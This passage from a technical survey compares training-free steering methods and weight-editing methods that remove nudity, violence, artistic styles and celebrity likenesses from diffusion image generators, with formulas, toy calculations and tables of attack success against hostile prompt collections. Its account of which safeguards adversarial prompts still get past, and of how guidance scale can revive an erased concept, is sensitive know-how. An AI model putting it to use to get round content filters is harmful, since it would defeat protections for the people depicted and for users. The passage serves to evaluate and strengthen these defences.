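The term $\log p(n)$ is the same for every image and drops out. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x\mid c)$ turns the average of the rest into a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{presence}=D(c\,\|\,\varnothing)-D(c\,\|\,n)$$

Presence is high when the prompt's images differ from images drawn without a prompt but resemble images of the unwanted concept. For diffusion models, each divergence is a weighted sum, over the sampling steps, of squared differences between noise predictions. The contribution of one step is therefore proportional to

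$$\|\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\|^2-\|\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(n)\|^2$$

The final image doesn't exist yet during sampling, so the estimate $P$ combines the contributions of the earlier steps with a look-ahead term based on the clean image that the current prediction implies. This term is the expression above multiplied by $k/2$, where $k$ sets its weight. To check the estimate, Choi and colleagues compared a whole-trajectory version of it with NudeNet's scores for the finished images and found a strong positive correlation.

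The sampler then looks for a new prediction $\epsilon^*$ as close as possible to $\epsilon(c)$ for which $P$ does not exceed a threshold τ. When the two squared distances are multiplied out, the squared term in the prediction cancels, so $P$ is linear in it. The allowed predictions fill one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest allowed point lies straight across it, in the direction $\Delta=\epsilon(n)-\epsilon(\varnothing)$. If $P$ is above τ, the solution is

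$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon(c)-\frac{P-\tau}{k\,\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta$$

If $P$ is at or below τ, the prediction stays as it is.

We can work through one step with the toy image from earlier, whose unconditional prediction was (0.7, 0.9) and conditional prediction was (0.5, 1). Suppose the prediction for the unwanted concept is (0.5, 1.1), $k$ is 2, τ is 0, and there are no earlier steps to count.

1. The direction Δ is (0.5, 1.1) − (0.7, 0.9) = (−0.2, 0.2), and its squared length is 0.08.
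2. The squared distance from the conditional prediction to the unconditional one is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and to the concept's prediction it is 0.01. The presence $P$ is therefore 0.04, which is above the threshold.
3. The weight is 0.04/(2 × 0.08) = 0.25.
4. The new prediction is (0.5, 1) − 0.25 × (−0.2, 0.2) = (0.55, 0.95).

The squared distance from the new prediction to each of the other two is 0.025, so the presence is now 0. For a harmless prompt with the prediction (0.8, 0.8), the presence would be 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16, and the method would leave the prediction unchanged. Negative prompting with a weight of 7.5 would subtract (−1.5, 1.5) from the predictions for both prompts.

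In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by a further factor, 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which takes the prediction past the boundary. Attack success on MMA-Diffusion was 41.7 percent with a factor of 1.4 and 16.4 percent with a factor of 1.8, so the smallest change that is sufficient according to the formula is evidently too small for real pictures.

### Results on hostile prompts

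Two of the methods in Choi and colleagues' comparison change the text vectors and leave the guidance formula unchanged. SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a subspace from the vectors of unsafe terms, finds the prompt words close to it, and removes the unsafe component from their vectors. Safe Text Embedding Guidance applies a safety classifier to the clean image predicted at each step, then shifts the prompt's vectors to raise the safety score. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that shifting the text causes less distortion than pushing the noisy image directly, because classifier scores are only rough approximations of probabilities.

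The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attack succeeds if NudeNet flags the image with a score above 0.6. CLIP score and FID come from 1,000 harmless COCO captions. FID measures the distance from the unmodified model's pictures, so a low value means harmless pictures changed little.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (three versions) | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
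|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 89.5–92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 68.5–80.0% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | 36.8–52.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 27.4–32.6% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 29.53 | 65.37 |
| Negative prompting | 16.8–21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
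| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 20.0–22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| ESD (edited weights) | 2.1–5.3% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.39 | 53.39 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1–2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance changes harmless pictures least and has the lowest attack success in the table on every collection except MMA-Diffusion, where Dynamic Negative Guidance does slightly better. ESD, which trains the weights toward a negatively guided prediction, comes close to Concept Removal Guidance only on Ring-A-Bell. Plain negative prompting does better than SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion on every collection.

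The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Choi and colleagues chose its seven negative terms by measuring which candidates scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the test collections. With eight terms written by the language model Grok, attack success rose to 5.3 percent on P4D and 27.1 percent on MMA-Diffusion, and FID rose to 40.17. Most of the advantage on P4D remains. They also tried a safer version of Dynamic Negative Guidance than the one in the table. At a temperature of 2, its attack success was 12.6 percent on P4D and 7.9 percent on MMA-Diffusion, and its FID rose only to 57.25.

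The threshold sets the balance between safety and fidelity. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 reduced attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 21.4 to 7.9 percent, but raised FID from 31.16 to 52.05, about the same as for negative prompting. Thresholds don't carry over between models; the group used 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75 for Stable Diffusion XL. On the larger model, the method had lower attack success than negative prompting (6.0 versus 20.5 percent on P4D), but FID was about 45 for both.

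The choice of sampler also affects how well these methods work. Switching to a deterministic sampler lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 16.4 to 9.9 percent for Concept Removal Guidance but raised it from 45.3 to 59.8 percent for negative prompting. An operator should therefore repeat the test with the sampler that the product will use.

Violence is harder to suppress than nudity. On three sets of hostile prompts for violent images, the Q16 classifier flagged 96.4 to 99.2 percent of the unmodified model's pictures. It flagged 25.2 to 29.6 percent under Concept Removal Guidance, 35.2 to 40.0 percent under Dynamic Negative Guidance, and 62.8 to 76.0 percent under negative prompting. Some of the flagged pictures may be false alarms.

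Each additional concept requires one more network evaluation per step. On an L40S graphics processor, generating an image took 3.20 seconds with nothing removed, 4.80 with nudity removed, and 6.42 with both nudity and violence removed. When both were removed, attacks succeeded slightly more often on the nudity prompts and slightly less often on the violence prompts, but FID rose to 43.15. Removing only nudity left the violence rate at 87 percent or higher, so operators have to name every concept they want removed.

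### Watching the image form

A negative prompt written in advance can't name everything that might appear, so Chang and colleagues have a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, write it during sampling. At ten of the 50 steps, most of them early, the sampler estimates the clean image from the current noisy state and passes it to this model, which returns a short description of any unsafe content. The description serves as the negative prompt until the next check. It can name just a single body part, and it changes when the unsafe content disappears.

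Chang and colleagues' method leaves harmless pictures nearly unchanged. With a weight of 20, the CLIP score was 0.311, against 0.312 without a negative prompt, and FID was 15.3, against 152.5 for a fixed negative prompt of the same weight. But the attack success rate on P4D was 11.3 percent, while the fixed prompt reduced it to zero. Chang and colleagues write that their method beats every fixed setting when safety and fidelity are considered together, but none of its settings matches the fixed prompt's lowest attack rates. An operator who has to block nearly all unwanted content and can accept damaged pictures would still choose the fixed prompt. The checks also slow generation to 29.7 seconds per image, compared with 12.0 with a fixed negative prompt and 8.0 without one.

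### Adding control to an existing safeguard

SAFREE selects what to filter based on the prompt, before sampling starts. A hostile prompt needn't contain any word close to the unsafe terms, which probably explains why about 60 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeed against it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) keeps SAFREE's filter but adjusts how it is used at every step. The method computes several quantities from the current noise predictions, including how well a possible correction matches the evidence of unsafe content, how compatible the correction is with the harmless part of the prompt, and how much the direction to suppress overlaps with the direction to preserve.

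The method then chooses among three modes: suppressing the unsafe content directly, applying a more cautious correction that protects the rest of the prompt, or adding nothing and letting SAFREE continue. A mode is available only if its overlap is low enough and its compatibility high enough, and it picks the available mode with the strongest evidence of unsafe content. A final factor reduces the correction as sampling progresses or the evidence weakens.

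| Safeguard | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | Attack success, UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 60.1% | 35.3% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with added control | 16.7% | 13.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 88.1% | 62.9% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with added control | 16.9% | 6.0% | 32.68 | 28.65 |

The FID values here aren't comparable with Choi and colleagues' because the unmodified model also has an FID here, 25.04. Adding the control improves FID for both safeguards but lowers the CLIP score by about 0.6, so the pictures match their prompts slightly less well. The control adds little time, 0.16 seconds on top of 4.94 for SAFREE.

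The method has five stages, and the paper tests each by replacing it with SAFREE's default behavior. Replacing a single stage raises attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7 percent to between 39.4 and 49.2 percent, depending on the stage. Each replacement undoes more than half of the improvement, so the stages depend heavily on one another, and an operator can't expect the full benefit from adopting only the simplest one.

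### Confining the change to a region

If the unwanted content occupies only part of the picture, the rest doesn't need to change. Safe Latent Diffusion already varies its correction across the picture, but it uses only the difference between two noise predictions to do so. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) locates the content with attention maps and example images.

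Before sampling, the operator divides a broad concept such as sexual content into families, for example naked bodies and sexual acts. Each family has harmful keywords, example images, and an anchor concept, the harmless concept to which the method redirects the picture. The anchor for "naked body" is "clothed person".

The method computes the cosine between the prompt's direction, $\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)$, and the direction of the broad concept. Once the cosine exceeds a threshold, the method applies the correction for the remaining steps.

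To decide where to act, the method passes the harmful keywords through the model's cross-attention layers, which produce a map of how strongly each location responds to them. It makes a second map from the example images in the same way. It then takes the higher of the two values at each location and assigns the location to the family with the strongest response.

**What to change.** Within each family's region, the sampler subtracts the direction of the harmful keywords and adds the direction of the anchor concept.

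Kil and colleagues tested the method on the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each of seven categories. A vision-language model labeled each image safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant, meaning the image no longer showed the requested scene. They counted partly unsafe images as safe, so their rates are more lenient than the attack success rates above. By this measure, 73.6 percent of the method's images were safe on average, compared with 54.5 percent for SAFREE and 35.0 percent for the unmodified model. The method's rate ranged from 46.7 percent for illegal activity to 98.3 percent for sexual content. The automatic labels matched human labels for 93 percent of the sexual images but only 70 percent of the harassment images.

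The average safe rate dropped to 65.7 percent without the keyword maps and 65.0 percent without the example images. For self-harm, which prompts often suggest without naming, removing the example images cut the rate from 58.3 to 35.0 percent. Acting at every step instead of waiting for the trigger lowered the average safe rate to 63.8 percent and the CLIP score from 0.255 to 0.240. More intervention therefore does not always raise the safe rate, at least when the test counts ruined pictures as failures.

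### What else the subtracted direction removes

All of these methods derive the unwanted direction from the model's own predictions, so concept entanglement affects them too. The prediction for "nudity" covers a whole picture, usually with a person, a pose, a face and a room. Suppose the direction has a component of 0.6 for "person" and 0.8 for "bare skin". To remove 1.6 units of "bare skin", the sampler must subtract the direction twice, which also removes 1.2 units of "person". Concept Removal Guidance limits the length of the subtraction but uses the same direction, so it removes the two features in the same proportion.

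An anchor concept can cancel some of this loss. If "clothed person" also has a component of 0.6 for "person" but none for bare skin, adding it while subtracting "naked body" leaves "person" unchanged. This works only if the anchor shares the features the user wants to keep, so a single anchor for a broad category isn't enough. When Kil and colleagues averaged their keywords and anchors over all families, the safe rate fell from 73.6 to 67.6 percent. Confining the change to a region protects the background, but preserving the person inside it still requires a good anchor.

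Entanglement also makes it hard to decide when to intervene. Kil and colleagues treat close alignment between the prompt's direction and the unwanted one as a reason to intervene, while *Decoupled Safety Control* treats overlap between the suppressed and preserved directions as a reason to hold back. In the toy step above, the cosine between the prompt's direction, (−0.2, 0.1), and the subtracted direction, (−0.2, 0.2), is about 0.95. The cosine alone can't show whether the prompt describes the unwanted concept or something harmless with many of the same features.

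Artistic styles show the damage to related concepts more directly than nudity does. Choi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked 30 people and GPT-4o to choose which artist each picture imitated from Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio.

| Method | Van Gogh recognized, people | Other artists recognized, people | Van Gogh recognized, GPT-4o | Other artists recognized, GPT-4o |
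|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 83.7% | 80.3% | 80% | 90% |
| Negative prompting | 37.6% | 81.6% | 40% | 74% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% | 15% | 70% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% | 10% | 78% |

Human judges found that neither Concept Removal Guidance nor negative prompting damaged the other four styles. However, GPT-4o recognized those styles less often under every method, with a drop of 12 percentage points under Concept Removal Guidance. With two other vision-language models as judges, that drop was 5 and 20 points. A single automatic judge is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a method leaves related styles intact.

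Removing one person's likeness also made other people less recognizable. When the group used Concept Removal Guidance to remove Leonardo DiCaprio from Stable Diffusion XL, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL recognized four other actors in 88 percent of their pictures, down from 99 percent. Negative prompting kept that figure at 96 percent but left DiCaprio recognizable in 75 percent of his pictures, compared with 25 percent under Concept Removal Guidance.

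## Removing a concept by editing the weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a steering method, so a developer who publishes a model has to change the weights instead. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* puts retraining on filtered images at 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, while editing an existing model takes between a few seconds and about an hour on one graphics processor. The basic editing procedures date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer papers build on them or use them as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, still compares its method with ESD, UCE and RECE.

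### Training the model away from a name

ESD uses negative guidance as a training target. It needs only the concept's name and a frozen copy of the original model, so it requires no training images.

1. The model under training generates a partly denoised image from the target's name, up to a random step.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
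3. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the edited model's prediction for the name moves toward the unconditional prediction minus the guidance direction.

With ε for the frozen copy, ε′ for the edited model and $c$ for the name, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\bigl\|\,\epsilon'(c)-\bigl[\epsilon(\varnothing)-\eta\,(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing))\bigr]\bigr\|^2$$

The target, in square brackets, is the frozen copy's unconditional prediction shifted away from the concept, with η setting the size of the shift. In the toy example, where the unconditional prediction was (0.7, 0.9) and the conditional one (0.5, 1), the target at η = 1 is (0.9, 0.8). The first number of the implied clean image falls from 1 with the conditional prediction to 0.7 with the target, below the 0.85 that the model estimates with no prompt. ESD is meant to divide the likelihood of each image by $p(c\mid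 x)^{\eta}$. The standard run takes 1,000 updates with one image each.

The result depends on which weights the trainer changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the concept's name. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net, which contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity. When ESD-u removed Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of it from pictures in other artists' styles.

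In *UnGuide*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on objects. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and classified the generated pictures with CLIP. After ESD-x, CLIP still recognized the erased object in 27 percent of the pictures prompted with its name and 32 percent of those prompted with a synonym, such as "hound" for "dog". With ESD-u, these figures were only 18 and 16 percent, but recognition of the nine other classes fell from 99 to 87 percent, whereas ESD-x lowered it only to 97 percent.

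The training target may matter more than the choice of layers. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that SDD, which uses a different target from ESD-x, produced much less nudity even though both methods changed only cross-attention. The paper suggests that negative guidance may be a poor target for something as common in the training data as nudity. *Obliviate* (2026) found that raising η generally strengthened erasure but reduced image quality, though in image generators that work token by token instead of by diffusion.

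### Solving for new attention matrices

UCE replaces training with a single calculation. In each cross-attention layer, one fixed matrix turns a token's text vector into its key and another turns it into its value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\bigl\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}\bigr\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\bigl\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\bigr\|^2$$

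$E$ is the list of concepts to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. The first sum is small when each erased name $c_i$ produces the output that the old matrix gave for its anchor concept $c_i^*$. For an artist the anchor can be "art", and for nudity Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt. The second sum is small when every preserved name produces the same output as before. Both sums are quadratic in $W$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum directly:

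$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{E}W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors cover every direction of the text space, so later versions add a small term that guarantees an inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes such a term and extends UCE with repeated updates that leave many entries of the new matrix at zero.

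A small invented case shows what UCE can and can't protect. Let text vectors have two numbers, and let the old matrix leave every vector unchanged. The horse is (1, 0), its anchor is (0, 1), and the preserved donkey is (0.6, 0.8). Exactly one matrix sends the horse to its anchor and keeps the donkey in place:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

A zebra at (0.8, 0.6), which is not on the list, now comes out as (0.45, 0.95). UCE therefore protects a neighbor concept reliably only if it is listed. Once the lists hold more vectors than each vector has entries, some vectors are combinations of others. UCE may then be unable to satisfy every constraint, and it returns the compromise with the smallest total squared error.

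Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. FID on COCO captions was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased, and 72.40 with 500 erased. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse FID for UCE, 77.72, with a different list of 100 artists. The number of concepts UCE can erase before FID rises sharply is evidently not fixed. The gap between the two 100-artist results may be due to the number of artists preserved, which was 900 in the original test and 100 in *Set You Straight*.

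UCE also leaves other inputs that can produce the concept. In the invented case, the new matrix maps the vector (−0.33, 1.33) to (1, 0), the horse's original output. RECE, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for such vectors. After each closed-form edit, it derives an embedding that still produces the target in the edited layers, adds it to the erase list, and solves again. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses three such rounds.

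Each added vector makes it harder to protect the neighbors. The donkey's vector equals 0.8 times the horse's plus 0.6 times the vector RECE found, so an edit that maps both to the anchor maps the donkey to (0, 1.4). Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers and conflict less often, but the damage also appears in tests. For the task of erasing 100 celebrities, Li and colleagues list an FID of 177.57 for RECE and 106.57 for UCE.

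Editing the token that names the concept also works poorly, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens and the end-of-text token collects the meaning of the whole prompt. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared closed-form edits that redirect different tokens. Redirecting the name token left an average attack success rate of 53 percent on four collections of hostile prompts, while redirecting the end-of-text token lowered it to 10 percent. FID was slightly worse with the end-of-text token (11.94 against 11.32).

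### Training against hostile prompts

AdvUnlearn and STEREO alternate between finding a prompt or embedding that makes the current model draw the target concept and changing the weights so that this input no longer works. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes AdvUnlearn as an extension of ESD with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a set of concepts to keep. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it edited the text encoder instead of the U-Net. STEREO uses the alternation to collect strong adversarial inputs, then goes back to the original model and erases the concept against all of them together.

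Li and colleagues list the following results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The counts are NudeNet detections on the full I2P set at a threshold of 0.6.

| Method | What it changes | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 315 | 14.41 | 30.69 |
| UCE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 182 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
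| ESD-u | All other U-Net layers | 123 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| RECE | Cross-attention, repeatedly | 66 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder, in its most robust form | 52 | 15.35 | 29.3 |

AdvUnlearn has the fewest detections, but its images also match harmless captions least well. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found a related tradeoff in adversarial erasure, where adding more adversarial prompts covered more of the target concept but also distorted more concepts meant to stay.

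Edited models do worse on adversarial prompts than on I2P prompts, which aren't adapted to the model. On P4D, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 84 percent for the unmodified model, 83 percent for ESD, 44 percent for UCE and 32 percent for RECE. Choi and colleagues measured only 15.2 percent for ESD on the same collection. The two groups set NudeNet's threshold differently, at 0.45 and 0.6, and may have used different variants of ESD. Both results contradict the claim in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that nobody can circumvent its edit, even with access to the weights.

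### What guidance does with the remainder

An edited model still uses classifier-free guidance, so the guidance scale *w* also multiplies any trace of the concept that the edit left in the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions.

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose an edit removes 90 percent of the gap between the two predictions for the erased name. At w = 1, the remaining pull toward the concept is 10 percent of the original. At w = 7.5, it is 0.1 × 7.5, or 75 percent of the pull in the unguided original model, and at w = 10 it equals that model's pull. In the toy example, the gap shrinks from (−0.2, 0.1) to (−0.02, 0.01), and guidance at 7.5 gives (0.7, 0.9) + 7.5 × (−0.02, 0.01) = (0.55, 0.975). The first number of the implied clean image is about 0.96, close to the original model's 1.

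The same multiplication helps when an edit works. If ESD trains perfectly at η = 1 and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, the gap between the predictions with and without the concept's name reverses exactly, and a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the push away from the concept by 7.5. The outcome depends on how well the training carries over to a given prompt. An adversarial prompt, or one that mentions a jockey, may keep most of its original gap, so guidance pushes the image toward the concept almost as strongly as before the edit.

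In a real model, an edit doesn't shrink the gap evenly in every direction or at every step, and the noisy image also changes as the pull weakens. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) still supports the basic account, arguing that guidance-based erasure redirects the model's conditional guidance and leaves its knowledge of the concept in place. No published study appears to test an erased model across a range of guidance scales, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Until someone measures it, testers should run an edited model at both the default scale and the highest scale users can select.

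### Treating the unconditional prediction

Closing the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions may not be enough to remove a concept, because the unconditional prediction can contain the concept too. The model computes this prediction without text, but still uses the noisy image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, note that the ideal unconditional prediction is an average of the predictions for all concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the noisy image. Once the image begins to look like a naked body, the prediction for "naked body" dominates the average.

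They demonstrated this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "naked woman", using guided sampling for the first part of the 50 steps and the unconditional prediction alone for the rest. After only five guided steps, the finished picture could still show explicit nudity. After 31 or 41, it looked much like the fully guided one. This was a single prompt on an unedited model, but it suggests that if an edit leaves some pull toward the concept in the first few steps, that can be enough to produce it.

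Their method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), combines the ESD loss at η = 1 with a second term for the unconditional prediction:

$$\bigl\|\,\epsilon'(\varnothing)-\bigl[\epsilon(\varnothing)-\lambda_1(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing))\bigr]\bigr\|^2$$

The target moves the unconditional prediction slightly away from the concept. The factor λ₁ grows from 0 at the start of sampling to 0.02 at the end, and the whole term has a weight of only 0.0001 in the loss. KSCU also trains on many rewordings of the concept's name, with shuffled words, random characters and noise added to the text vectors.

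For nudity and objects, the "key steps" are the last 70 percent of sampling. Training cycles through them from earliest to latest and gradually drops the earliest. Zhang and colleagues argue that early steps set the layout of a picture, so training on them damages pictures in general without reaching the details that define a concept.

Their evidence for the damage is mixed. Restricting ESD to the first 70 percent of steps raised its FID from 15.4 to 69.7, but the same restriction gave KSCU an FID of 15.6, only modestly worse than the standard version's 14.1. Using every step raised KSCU's FID to 18.8. Using only the last 60 percent hurt it more, reducing the share of nudity removed from 96.5 to 79.7 percent.

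The table shows their nudity test on 931 sexual prompts from I2P. The second column gives the share of NudeNet detections that disappeared. The attacks are prompts optimized against each edited model.

| Method | Nudity removed | Attack success | FID | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 | 2,557 s |
| RECE | 85.4% | 87.5% | 15.0 | 22 s |
| ANT | 99.9% | 5.3% | 25.4 | 3,016 s |
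| KSCU | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 | 546 s |

KSCU has the best FID, but almost half of the attacks still succeed. Its other results depend on the kind of concept. It removed artistic styles completely, but a classifier still found erased objects in 30 percent of the pictures. When Zhang and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once, KSCU removed more than 99 percent of them, but a recognizer identified only 26 percent of the celebrities who were meant to stay. For ESD and RECE, that second figure was about 1 percent or less.

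The key-step schedule alone also improved ESD, raising the share of nudity removed to 90.5 percent, lowering attack success to 62.7 percent and slightly improving FID. The unconditional term trades image quality for robustness. With λ₁ at 0, the term only keeps the unconditional prediction unchanged, and FID improves to 13.5 while attack success rises to 54.9 percent. Multiplying the term's weight by ten lowers attack success to 30.1 percent but worsens FID to 16.3.

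### Reversing guidance after the layout has formed

Li and colleagues based their method, ANT, on the observation that flipping the sign of the guidance direction partway through sampling in an unedited model preserves the picture's structure but removes the attribute in the prompt. In their examples, a doctor turns into a fashion model and a man into a woman. The flip destroys the structure if it comes too early and changes only fine details if it comes too late.

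ANT trains this behavior into the weights, with four terms in its loss:

- **Early steps, with the name.** The prediction should match what the original model gives under ordinary guidance.
- **Middle and late steps, with the name.** The prediction should match the unconditional prediction minus the guidance direction, as in ESD.
- **Early steps, without a prompt.** The unconditional prediction should stay as it was.
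- **Middle and late steps, without a prompt.** The unconditional prediction should again stay as it was.

Leaving the early steps out of training isn't enough to protect them, because all steps share the same weights. Li and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities while preserving another 100. They used the loss inside MACE, an existing framework that trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons with a closed-form solution. Accuracy is the share of portraits in which a recognizer identifies the right person.

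| Terms in the loss | Accuracy, erased celebrities | Accuracy, preserved celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Reversal at middle and late steps | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| The same, with early steps held in place | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| All four terms | 4.3% | 88.1% |
| Unmodified model | 96.5% | 93.9% |

On I2P, ANT reduced nudity detections from the original model's 743 to 23, with an FID of 14.44 and a CLIP score of 30.64. Most of that success seems to come from the choice of weights, not from the reversal. ANT maps which weights respond strongly to the concept for many prompts and random seeds, then trains only the weights that appear in every map. When Li and colleagues trained the whole U-Net with the same loss, they counted 295 detections, hardly fewer than ESD-x. When they selected weights using a map from a single prompt and seed, they counted 323.

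Zhang and colleagues obtained much worse image quality from ANT, with distortions across large areas of the pictures, so they dismiss its low attack success rate as a sign of a broken model. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* makes the general point that a model that can't produce coherent images is trivially robust. Both groups measured FID on 30,000 COCO captions, so the disagreement probably comes from how each trained ANT. Settling it would require a third run.

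KSCU and ANT also differ in how they treat the unconditional prediction. ANT keeps it fixed because it points toward the average of all pictures, and changing it can affect many concepts at once. KSCU pushes it away from the target concept because the unconditional prediction continues what the first denoising steps began. KSCU's results are consistent with both arguments, since this change made the model more robust but its pictures slightly worse.

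Chen and colleagues' method, TRCE, trains the early steps, contradicting the view that training should spare them. After its closed-form edit of the end marker, it trains both predictions during the first half of sampling, toward a safe description such as "a person wearing clothes" and away from the unsafe one. At most 2 percent of attacks succeeded on each of the four collections of hostile prompts. FID, measured against the original model's pictures, was 12.08, compared with 11.94 after the closed-form edit alone. The layout may survive because the safe description still steers the early steps toward a plausible picture. Without the closed-form edit, 48 percent of the P4D attacks succeeded, evidently because the prompt brought the nudity back in the later steps.

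### Choosing between two models for each prompt

UnGuide keeps the original model and decides for each prompt how far to use the edited one. Its edit is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that a developer can switch on or off. The adapter learns from a loss like ESD's, with an anchor concept in place of the empty prompt. At each step the sampler computes an ordinary guided prediction from both models and combines them:

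**combined prediction = m × original model's guided prediction + (1 − m) × adapted model's guided prediction**

At m = 1, the result is the original model's prediction. For prompts that contain the erased concept, UnGuide uses m = −1. The result is then twice the adapted model's prediction minus the original model's, which moves it past the adapted prediction, further away from the concept.

This counteracts the leftover gap. Suppose again that the adapter leaves 10 percent of the original gap and that the two unconditional predictions agree. At m = −1 the combined gap is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, which a guidance scale of 7.5 turns into a push of 6 away from the concept. The adapted model alone would have a pull of 0.75 toward it. If the adapter leaves half the gap, the combined pull is zero. If the adapter has no effect on the prediction for a prompt, the two models agree and changing m makes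 no difference.

To choose m, UnGuide partly denoises several random starts with the original model and measures how far the two models' noise predictions differ. It repeats the measurement with an empty prompt. If the average difference is larger for the user's prompt than for the empty one, UnGuide treats the user's prompt as containing the erased concept. Polowczyk and colleagues used 10 starts and 10 of the 50 denoising steps for nudity, and 30 starts and 25 steps for objects.

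On the ten CIFAR-10 classes, CLIP recognized the erased object in 6.5 percent of images generated from its name and 7.7 percent of those generated from synonyms. It recognized the other classes in 98.7 percent of their images, about the same as for the original model. When UnGuide erased nudity, NudeNet counted 31 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. FID was 14.85, and the CLIP score was 29.61, compared with the original model's CLIP score of 31.34. UnGuide sets m to 1 for harmless captions and should then reproduce the original model's output exactly, so the lower CLIP score suggests that its test mistook a fair number of harmless captions for nudity. The main experiments do not include hostile prompts.

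UnGuide takes more computation to run than a permanent edit because it uses trial runs to choose m and, whenever m isn't 1, needs guided predictions from two models at each step. It also requires the intact original weights, so it suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it can't protect a model that others download.

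## Estimating what removal will cost related concepts

Wang and colleagues attribute both leakage and collateral damage to overlap between concepts inside the model. A developer can measure this overlap before editing anything, and the measurement is useful as a rough warning. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that no robust method can avoid collateral damage, but it has serious gaps.

### A horse and a donkey in three numbers

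Suppose a model represents an animal with three numbers. The first stands for features that horses and donkeys share, such as hooves and a mane, the second for features only horses have, and the third for features only donkeys have:

$$\text{horse}=(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)\qquad \text{donkey}=(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

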